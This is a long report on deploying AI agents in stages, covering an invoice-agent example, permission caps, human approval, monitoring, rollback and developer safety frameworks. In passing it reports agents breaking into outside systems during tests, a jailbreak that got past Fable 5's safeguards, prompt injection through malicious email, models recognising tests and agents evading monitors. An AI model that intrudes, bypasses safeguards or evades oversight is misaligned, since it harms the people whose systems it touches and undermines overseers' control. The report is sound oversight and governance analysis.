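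The measures and pass marks should stay fixed throughout. Lonkar distinguishes three results at a gate: the evidence supports the agent, the evidence counts against it, or there isn't enough evidence either way. The last two leave the agent at its current stage, but the company should record which one occurred, since an agent with evidence against it needs repair, while one with too little evidence needs more testing.

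If an AI judge does the counting, someone has to check the judge too. In Lonkar's statistical simulation, each campaign tested ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful. When the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gate that used its scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while a gate that first corrected the scores against a more reliable procedure accepted no harmful updates. The correction used at least 5,000 extra samples per update for each measure, far more than an accounts department could get people to label.

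The company also needs conditions for returning the agent to an earlier stage. A single payment to an unverified account is enough, but ordinary mistakes need a threshold, because even a good agent makes some. Suppose the company goes back to approving every payment if clerks notice five failures in a week. An agent that does harm in exactly 0.6% of runs would trigger this about once a year by chance. If its rate rose to 2.4%, as in the supplier example, it would trigger the rule in the first week 71% of the time and within two weeks 92% of the time. This works only if the company still employs enough clerks to approve every payment.

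The hardest question is which changes restart the count. Reid and colleagues write that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool means "effectively testing a different agent". Lonkar would sort changes into risk tiers before testing them, from rewording in the lowest tier to new access to sensitive data or payments in the highest. The company can test how much wording matters by rephrasing the prompt several ways in simulation, as Reid and colleagues also suggest. If the agent behaves much the same each time, a small edit needs only a short retest. Under the release criteria, the invoice agent already returns to supervised work after a new model, tool or permission. A new kind of invoice needs its own count but needn't affect the other counts.

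Restarting the stages for every new model causes long delays when models change quickly. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview about nine weeks after announcing the earlier model. The invoice company's pilot takes two months, and the wait for statements takes up to another month. If its vendor released models that often, the agent would never leave the pilot. The company can keep using the old version for as long as the vendor supports it, while running the new one in shadow use.

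It should also compare every new version with the same fixed reference, so that small declines don't accumulate unnoticed. When the reference becomes outdated, Lonkar requires testing the new reference directly against the old one, with a stated tolerance. The total decline since the first version then cannot exceed the sum of the tolerances, provided the tests measure the same thing each time.

### California's permits for driverless vehicles

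California law requires autonomous vehicles to go through similar stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer tests first with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. The mileages below come from the rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

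| What the manufacturer wants | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| To test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver |
| To deploy driverless vehicles | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver | Another 500,000 miles, without a driver |
| To make a listed change to a driverless testing permit | 25,000 miles with a test driver | 250,000 miles with a test driver |

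These distances can't show that a vehicle is safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles to show that a driverless car causes no more deaths than human drivers, and a light vehicle's 100,000 miles are less than 0.04% of that. The rules don't require a clean record either. But the miles have to cover the full range of conditions in which the vehicle will operate, and the manufacturer has to report collisions, hard braking and system failures along the way, which provides data on near misses.

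The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, and the decision rests on the DMV's judgement. The department must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" before it allows deployment, but the rules don't define that term, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out.

Seven changes to a driverless testing permit require the extra miles, including new areas, new types of road, different hours and a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher. The list leaves out new versions of the driving software, so an adopter that copied it would miss the change most likely to alter an agent's behaviour. Waymo's internal approvals do cover safety-relevant software updates.

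The rules are more useful as a model for scaling back a deployment. The DMV can reduce the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, or require a test driver in the car again, without suspending the permit. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must show how it fixed the problem. The invoice company could write down similar restrictions in advance, such as fewer runs a day or a lower payment limit.

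### Stages of autonomy and stages of access

The stages described so far control what an agent may do on its own. Developers also use stages to control who may use a model. People call both "gradual release", so the two are easy to confuse.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) sets out five levels of permitted autonomy for agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. At the first level, the agent does a single task when someone calls on it. At the second, it only gives advice. At the third, it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval unless the action is reversible or its potential damage is limited. At the fourth, it pursues a goal within fixed constraints without approval for individual steps. At the fifth, it has standing authority to make decisions under a policy.

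The agent's capability sets the highest level it could have. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and go down a level if it isn't. If even the first level is too risky, the organisation has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at the first three levels, so an organisation shouldn't expect every deployment to end in full use. In their terms, shadow use of the invoice agent is at the second level and the pilot is at the third.

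The best-known early example of staged access is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Citing the danger of misuse, OpenAI published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Anyone could download each version, so although OpenAI could delay the next release, it could not withdraw the versions people already had. By August, other researchers had published a model similar in size to the full GPT-2.

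Today's leading developers mostly keep their models on their own servers, so they can choose who has access and change that decision later. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and reports that access was extended to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations.

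A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic staged access by subject as well as by user. It opened Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, while Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model, stayed with selected partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for risky requests, including those about cyberattacks and most of biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

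Anthropic reversed that stage three days after the release. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, and it barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could withdraw access at once because it kept the models on its own servers, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that a new classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

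Google moved faster with Gemini 4 Carbon. According to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026), a select group of cybersecurity defenders received the model in late October. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November.

These stages mainly address the risk that people will misuse a model, and their main benefit is giving defenders time to fix their software. They provide little evidence about whether an agent will pay the right supplier, so the invoice company still has to start at the first stage of its own deployment when a vendor makes a model generally available.

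### Objections to working in stages

One weakness of staged deployment is that small groups encounter too little variety, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. If a certain kind of invoice turns up in one run out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a 1,000-run pilot will not include it at all. The company can partly make up for this by adding its strangest invoices from past years to the simulation, and by choosing pilot suppliers that differ from one another rather than the most convenient ones. Neither helps with a situation that has never come up before, which is a reason to keep a limit on losses at every stage, including the last.

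Slow harms can pass every gate, because the decision at each gate is based only on what people have noticed by then. An agent that applies an expired discount might underpay a supplier slightly for a year before anyone complains. The company can keep some close checking in place permanently. If clerks fully re-examine 20 random runs a month, then over three months they have a 95% chance of encountering a flaw that affects 5% of runs, though they still have to recognise it. The chance is only 6% for a flaw that affects one run in 1,000, so these checks help with common mistakes that go unnoticed, but not with rare ones.

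Deploying in stages doesn't prevent harms that can happen in full at the first live stage. An agent with access to the customer database can leak it on the first day of a pilot with one user. Even shadow use carries this risk if the agent reads real emails and can reach the internet, because a malicious email could contain instructions to send data out. Simulation is safe only if the agent can't reach real systems from inside it, and Claude models broke into real companies during tests that weren't closed off in this way. The company should therefore set the agent's permissions before the first stage on the assumption that it will misbehave, and use invented customer data for as long as possible. Starting small doesn't make a job safe if the agent can't do it without the power to cause an irreversible disaster.

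The remaining objection is that commercial pressure makes the gates between stages a formality. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. The 150 organisations added in June had Mythos Preview for a week before Fable 5 came out, which was too little time for their experience to have much influence on the decision to release it. Google's restricted stage lasted about two weeks.

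A quick release doesn't by itself prove that a gate was a formality. Anthropic had said in April that wider access depended on better safeguards, and it built them. It doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before release. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a paid contest without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. Under pressure to release quickly, Anthropic blocked too many requests rather than too few. But it released the model even though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic hadn't published a pass mark, so outsiders couldn't tell whether that result should have stopped the release.

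A company can check its gates by counting how often they have blocked or delayed a release. If they never have, either every agent was ready or the gates do nothing, and the second explanation becomes more likely with each approval. OpenAI's pauses are at least evidence that a developer sometimes stops. An expiry date, like the invoice agent's three months, also helps, because the agent loses its autonomy if nobody reviews the evidence in time.

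## Permissions, human approval and the means to stop

Besides setting an expiry date for an agent's release, a company can restrict the agent's permissions, have a person approve certain actions, monitor the runs, and prepare to stop the agent and undo its work. None of these conditions reveals how often the agent would do harm. Some limit the damage however often harm occurs, while others work only if a person or another AI system notices the problem in time.

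### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng and colleagues rate an agent's capability on a five-level scale, separate from their levels of permission. The scale runs from a model that recognises patterns to a system that could run an operation by itself. They apply both scales to an ExxonMobil agent that looks after sensor data from drilling. When someone asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, a supervising agent has one specialised agent find them, another read the logs to work out the cause, and a third start a repair job. Each specialised agent is at the third level of capability, but the system as a whole is at the fourth because the agents can plan and finish an entire workflow together.

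ExxonMobil nevertheless holds it at the third level of permission, where a person approves consequential actions and can intervene. A badly run repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. Zheng and colleagues describe the repairs as reversible but warn that a bad one can degrade the data without any visible sign. Such a repair can be undone only if somebody notices the damage while a good copy still exists.

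A second agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of acting under supervision, but ExxonMobil only lets it give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

Keeping the two ratings apart stops a company from treating a better model as a reason to give the agent more freedom, but it doesn't determine how much freedom is safe. The framework relies on ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires for that, and they can't provide a failure rate that nobody has measured.

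The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes writing down an agent's permissions in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent in one workflow and sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each action with serious consequences, the profile records whether it is reversible, what check it needs, and who approves it. The invoice agent's profile might permit payments of up to $2,500 to known suppliers, require a check before the agent pays a supplier whose account details have changed, and prohibit the agent from editing its own limits.

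When one agent calls on another, the profile also allows the second agent to do only what both have permission to do. If the invoice agent can't add suppliers, it can't have a purchasing agent add one.

A written limit protects the company only if software enforces it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends access controls that stop an agent from calling a tool over instructions not to call it. One of its case studies is a payroll agent at the data company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits.

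Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Turning a $5 million loss into a $2,000 one

In the first release of the invoice agent, clerks handle all new accounts. Suppose the company later restores the agent's permission to update suppliers' bank details, and the agent enters a thief's account because of a forged email. Without any limits, the company could lose $5 million in the payments that follow.

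The company therefore uses both the one-day hold and a cap. During the hold, a clerk calls the supplier on the number already on file. Under the cap, no more than $2,500 can go to a changed account until the supplier confirms that the money arrived.

If the call exposes the forgery, the clerk cancels the payment and no money leaves the bank. The company still has to restore the old bank details and look for other forgeries, which costs about $2,000, the same as an ordinary harmful run.

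| Limits in place | Cost if the clerk's call exposes the forgery | Cost if it doesn't, or nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | No time to call | $5 million |
| Cap only | No time to call | $4,500 |
| One-day hold only | $2,000 | $5 million |
| Both | $2,000 | $4,500 |

The company needs both the hold and the cap. Without the cap, a clerk who forgets to call could cost the company $5 million. Without the hold, every successful forgery costs $2,500 on top of the clean-up. With both, the loss is small enough that the company can tell whether the agent breaks even from a few hundred clean runs instead of about a million.

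A thief who forged emails from 100 suppliers could still take $250,000, so the company also needs a cap on the total going to unconfirmed accounts. About 100 payments a month go to new accounts. Under these limits, clerks would spend about 17 hours a month on confirmation calls, at ten minutes a call, and suppliers that really have changed banks would be paid late.

### Approval and habit

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user chooses. It lists payments as irreversible. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every payment the invoice agent makes, or about 100 a day. If a clerk had to approve every step, they would get 4,000 requests a day, or one every seven seconds.

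People who face so many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If 8 of the invoice agent's 2,000 proposed payments were harmful, a clerk who made no mistakes would still approve 99.6% of the 2,000. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger questions that come up less often.

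An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one approval request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results while making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less at stake than a clerk responsible for the company's money. Clerks may well do better, but the decline over a session is a good reason not to give them a long queue.

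Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands the check missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16.

Approval is more useful when companies save it for a few decisions. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorts requests to its IT support agent by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The invoice company could ask clerks to approve only payments to changed accounts, about five a day, and rely on the cap for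 the rest.

IMDA suggests checking whether people are still reviewing the agent's proposals properly by tracking how often they reject or change them and how quickly they answer. A low rejection rate could mean either a careless clerk or a good agent, and planting errors shows which. Clerks as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch about 7 of 50 planted errors, far fewer than the 32 that the release criteria require.

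The company also has to decide what happens when no clerk is available. IMDA recommends denying the action by default, which for most invoices means only a short delay.

### How much agent work people review

People usually approve one action at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over many actions. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory, as OpenAI's does, can catch more. But AI systems do nearly all of this monitoring, and people see only a small part of what the agents did.

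*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity inside the leading developers reaches a dedicated human safety review. The estimate is based on figures the companies had published.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent activity | Tens of millions of records in five months | Roughly 50 to 100 million records a week |
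| Sent to people for review | About 1,000 in the five months | About 50 a week |
| Share | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.0001% or less |

According to IT Brief UK, many of OpenAI's 1,000 cases came from staff deliberately testing the monitor, so people reviewed an even smaller share of real work. The total for Anthropic is an inference from the company's report that its monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, or one to two in every thousand, on its most-used internal platform. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also gives a figure of about 50 reviews a week.

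The estimate leaves out engineers who check an agent's code as part of their ordinary work, so people may look at some of the other 99.99%. Reviewing a small share could also be enough if the monitors reliably chose the worst cases. But at Anthropic, automated filters reduce 100,000 flagged records to 50, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the company hasn't extensively tested the summaries its reviewers rely on or the reviewers themselves. They also found no published test of human reviewers at OpenAI.

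One proposal is to plant flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. This count would be far more informative than the share of work reviewed, because it would show how much harm goes unnoticed.

Even a correct alert may come too late. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The invoice agent would complete about 35 runs in that time. If a fault made every run lose the maximum of $2,500, the company would lose about $87,500 after the alert.

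A serious fault can also produce more alerts than people can read. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 alerts would take almost two years to review. A company could review faster in an emergency, but letting the monitor pause the agent without waiting for a person would be safer.

### Pausing and rolling back

IMDA suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review and halting the agent after serious ones until a person has reviewed them. For the invoice company, pausing for an hour forgoes about $190 in savings, while an hour of faulty runs could cost $31,250. The company should therefore pause whenever there is more than a 0.6% chance that every run is losing the maximum. Most of these pauses would be false alarms, but the company would still lose less money than if it kept the agent running.

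Pausing an agent mid-run can itself cause problems. If the agent has paid a bill but not yet recorded the payment, whoever takes over may pay it again. The company needs a list of unfinished runs and a clerk to check them against the bank's records before work resumes.

The World Economic Forum wants organisations to show, before releasing an agent, that they can pause it, revoke its access and restore the workflow without delay. Pausing one copy of the agent doesn't stop the others, but revoking the agent's password to the payment page stops every copy that uses it. Restoring the workflow requires clerks who still know how to pay invoices without the agent.

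Someone also has to decide when a pause can end. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. It then resumed most of its training but kept some environments closed until staff could review them by hand. Without a set condition for ending a pause, people under pressure may restart an agent only because nothing has gone wrong during the pause.

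Rollback is harder than stopping because it has to undo what the agent has already done. The company can't unsend an email or take back information that another company has read, and a thief may move stolen money before the company asks for it back. Other people also act on what an agent does, so a mistaken order may become a contract the supplier can legally enforce.

Even restoring a database can do damage. About five suppliers a day change their bank details. If the company discovers a forged change after three days and restores the old register, it also erases about 15 genuine changes, and the next payments to those suppliers go to the wrong accounts. The company should reverse only the forged change, which requires a complete change log that the agent can't edit.

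### Which conditions can replace evidence

A deployment condition can replace evidence about an agent's failure rate only if it works no matter how badly the agent behaves. If the condition depends on the agent's behavior, it replaces one unknown with another, although the new one may be easier to measure.

| Condition | What it guarantees if the agent misbehaves | What the company still has to find out |
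|---|---|---|
| Withheld permission | The agent can't take the action through that account | Whether it has another route |
| Payment cap | A maximum loss for each run or account | How many runs a fault affects before someone stops it |
| Delay | Time for a check | How often the check finds the problem |
| Human approval | Nothing | The share of harmful actions that people reject |
| Trajectory monitor | Nothing | How many harmful runs it misses, and how long stopping takes |
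| Rollback | Nothing, unless the harm stays inside systems the company can restore | How soon people notice, and whether the backup works |
| Written instruction to the agent | Nothing | Whether the agent still follows it late in a long run |

Approval and monitoring still reduce harm. A check that stops 89% of dangerous actions makes the harm about nine times rarer, but a company that doesn't know the original rate can't tell how often the harm will still happen. That may be good enough for duplicate payments, which the company can afford and count, but not for a $5 million loss, because the company couldn't tell whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

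Naming a person responsible for the agent can also give a false sense of security. Naming someone helps a great deal if that person can stop the agent and is on duty while it runs, but otherwise it only determines who is blamed if something goes wrong.

Monitoring also becomes less reliable as agents get better at avoiding it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing its model to build new safeguards, but doesn't accept that catching each attempt to get around restrictions is a lasting solution. An invoice company can avoid depending on monitoring by withholding permissions and capping payments. A developer whose agent needs broad access to code and computers can set fewer hard limits, so it still needs evidence about how the agent behaves.

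## Who decides in companies, and who checks them

At the companies that build the strongest models, a few senior people decide whether to deploy a model after weighing the evidence about its behaviour. They follow written rules called safety frameworks, which mostly cover catastrophic harm such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. The companies wrote these rules and can change them, although laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosure. At companies that adopt the models, the decision often depends on a risk assessor who is used to software with a fixed list of functions.

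### How three developers decide

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risk, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. The policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

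The two officers then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Normally neither body has to approve the report, but both must do so if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers would create anyway. Requiring their approval here is sensible, because a company with competitors can nearly always argue that they are no safer.

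The policy sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must always stop. The first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In a close race, the decision depends on the judgement of the two people who sign.

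At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and the company's leadership decides. The group is made up of leaders from across the company and bases its advice on reports about the model's capabilities and safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

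OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August, after its agents had broken into outside systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and error. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework when it classified Astra as the company's first "Critical" model.

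Accounts differ on who now prepares the advice. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available. Under that wording, a first release to selected users, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's, might not need the same approval.

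| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | In-house specialists | Staff, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | A corporate governance body |
| What the company publishes | A risk report every three to six months, and an analysis of any significantly more capable model it releases | Its findings with each frontier release | Its framework and some safety cases, such as the one for Gemini 2.5 |
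| When the rules cover internal deployment | When the risk from misalignment or automated research significantly exceeds what Anthropic has already analysed in public | When a model reaches "Critical", and for some risks from misalignment | When a model with advanced AI research skills goes into large-scale internal use |

All three frameworks partly cover internal deployment. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments because models that can do AI research may be dangerous before release. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes OpenAI's attention to misalignment in internal use. But it objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework commits the company to little. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes alignment tests and close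 monitoring for models used internally.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a test for arrangements like these. A company should be able to name the person who owns each decision, say when the arrangement began, provide a number that someone else can check, and give an example of a stop that it has used or tested. Anthropic does best on the first point, because its policy gives the decision to two identifiable people. When the decision belongs to "leadership" or a "governance body", an outsider can't tell whom to question. OpenAI has better evidence of a working stop, since it has paused both training and internal access. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them the most informative figure, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to publish it.

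### Anthropic's two risk reports

A risk report has to explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Anthropic's first, from February 2026, covered, among other things, the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and published its conclusions on 8 May, about ten weeks later. It issued two versions of its review because Anthropic was going to revise the report. Throughout those ten weeks, Anthropic's staff worked with a stronger model, Mythos Preview.

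The second report, from August, covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July. The 186-page report examines misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. It also covers an unreleased system (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support the lower rating.

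Anthropic gives four reasons for that rating. It considers its models unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and it expects little harm from the misbehaviour it already knows about. It also thinks its assessments would probably have revealed any severe misalignment that affects everything a model does. If some misalignment remains, it thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. But Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence for several of these claims at once.

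The August report also disclosed failures in Anthropic's own procedures. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the August report's other disclosures, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored. Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, whereas a company that published only test results could have left these failures out.

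### Was the discussion of Mythos Preview late?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force when Mythos Preview went into internal use, had two rules about new models between risk reports. When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis. It also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

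Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and some outside partners had it weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic published its discussion with the announcement on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Critics argued that the discussion was late under the first rule and perhaps under the second.

The dispute over the first rule is about the word "publicly". On the strict reading, any release outside the company counts, so the discussion was due when the first partners got access. On the lenient reading, a deployment is public only when anyone can use the model, which was never true of Mythos Preview. The lenient reading is closer to ordinary English. But Anthropic's system card cited the rule when explaining the April publication, which suggests that the company thought a restricted release was enough to trigger it. If so, an earlier release to fewer partners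 would seem to count too.

Whether Anthropic met the second rule depends on what "significant" means and when the 30 days began. Anthropic described the risk as higher than for previous models, so a critic can argue that the risk exceeded that from public models and that the deadline fell in late March. The company could answer that a risk it called "very low" was not significant. It could also argue that the 30 days began only when it made a determination, so 7 April met the deadline if that determination came on or after 8 March.

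Because the second rule set no deadline for the determination, outsiders can't show that Anthropic broke it, and the rule did little to ensure that they would hear promptly about a risky internal model.

Anthropic has since reworded the rule, and the test in version 3.4 is whether the risks of an internal model "significantly exceed" those of every model the company has analysed in public. A very low risk can therefore qualify if it is a large enough increase. The 30 days still begin when Anthropic makes a determination, with no deadline for making one, and the section still doesn't define public deployment. A company writing a similar rule could prevent an open-ended delay by counting from the first day of use.

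### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can check some of these judgements if the company gives them access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes access to each company's most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning.

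METR had much less information when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Even an unused veto makes a review harder to interpret, because readers can't know whether the company has suppressed other reviews.

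In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much closer access. Anthropic set out the terms of its arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI did the same in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the August report | The report | Veto or redact them |
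| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | What an employee can see, or close to it, for six METR staff | Require narrow redactions, but not veto them |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in November | What falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Close access can reveal problems that documents don't. For example, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

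Charnock and colleagues list what developers should tell outsiders about the models they use internally, including how long agents work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors. Because some of this information could help competitors or help a misaligned model evade its safeguards, they suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators.

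None of this access includes the power to stop a release, and Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories outsiders can only ask, warn or publish. Delays also matter, because a finding published a month after a release can't affect the decision to release. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave its trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision by the time the board receives the report, which is about when the reviewers' 30 days to comment begin.

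Outside evaluators with a veto might block a useful model out of caution or because they don't understand the product. A more modest rule would require the company to wait for the evaluators' findings and answer any objections in writing before releasing the model.

### Handing the decision to agents

People still make the go or no-go decisions at the leading developers, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that developers may soon delegate some of these decisions to AI agents. They use "handoff" to mean the process in which a developer passes its research to AI agents, and they divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. The handoff is least advanced in decision-making, which includes choosing what to research and authorising steps that would be harmful or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents.

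They expect the pressure to come from speed. A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so once agents do most of the work, the people who approve it slow everything down. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human. A developer that keeps people in charge gives up more speed as its agents improve, and its rivals may not accept the same delay.

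Pistillo and colleagues see early signs of the change. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But neither example involves an agent approving a deployment. A company can let agents run experiments and still withhold the authority to release a model, just as the invoice company can withhold permission to change bank details. The warning is a forecast from an organisation that OpenAI has engaged to assess its models and that stands to gain from more outside checking.

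A person can also sign off on a deployment while agents produce all the evidence behind the decision. Agents already generate the data and environments for testing other models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but a model with the same blind spots as the one under assessment could miss the most important errors. Pistillo and colleagues cite standard alignment tests that failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

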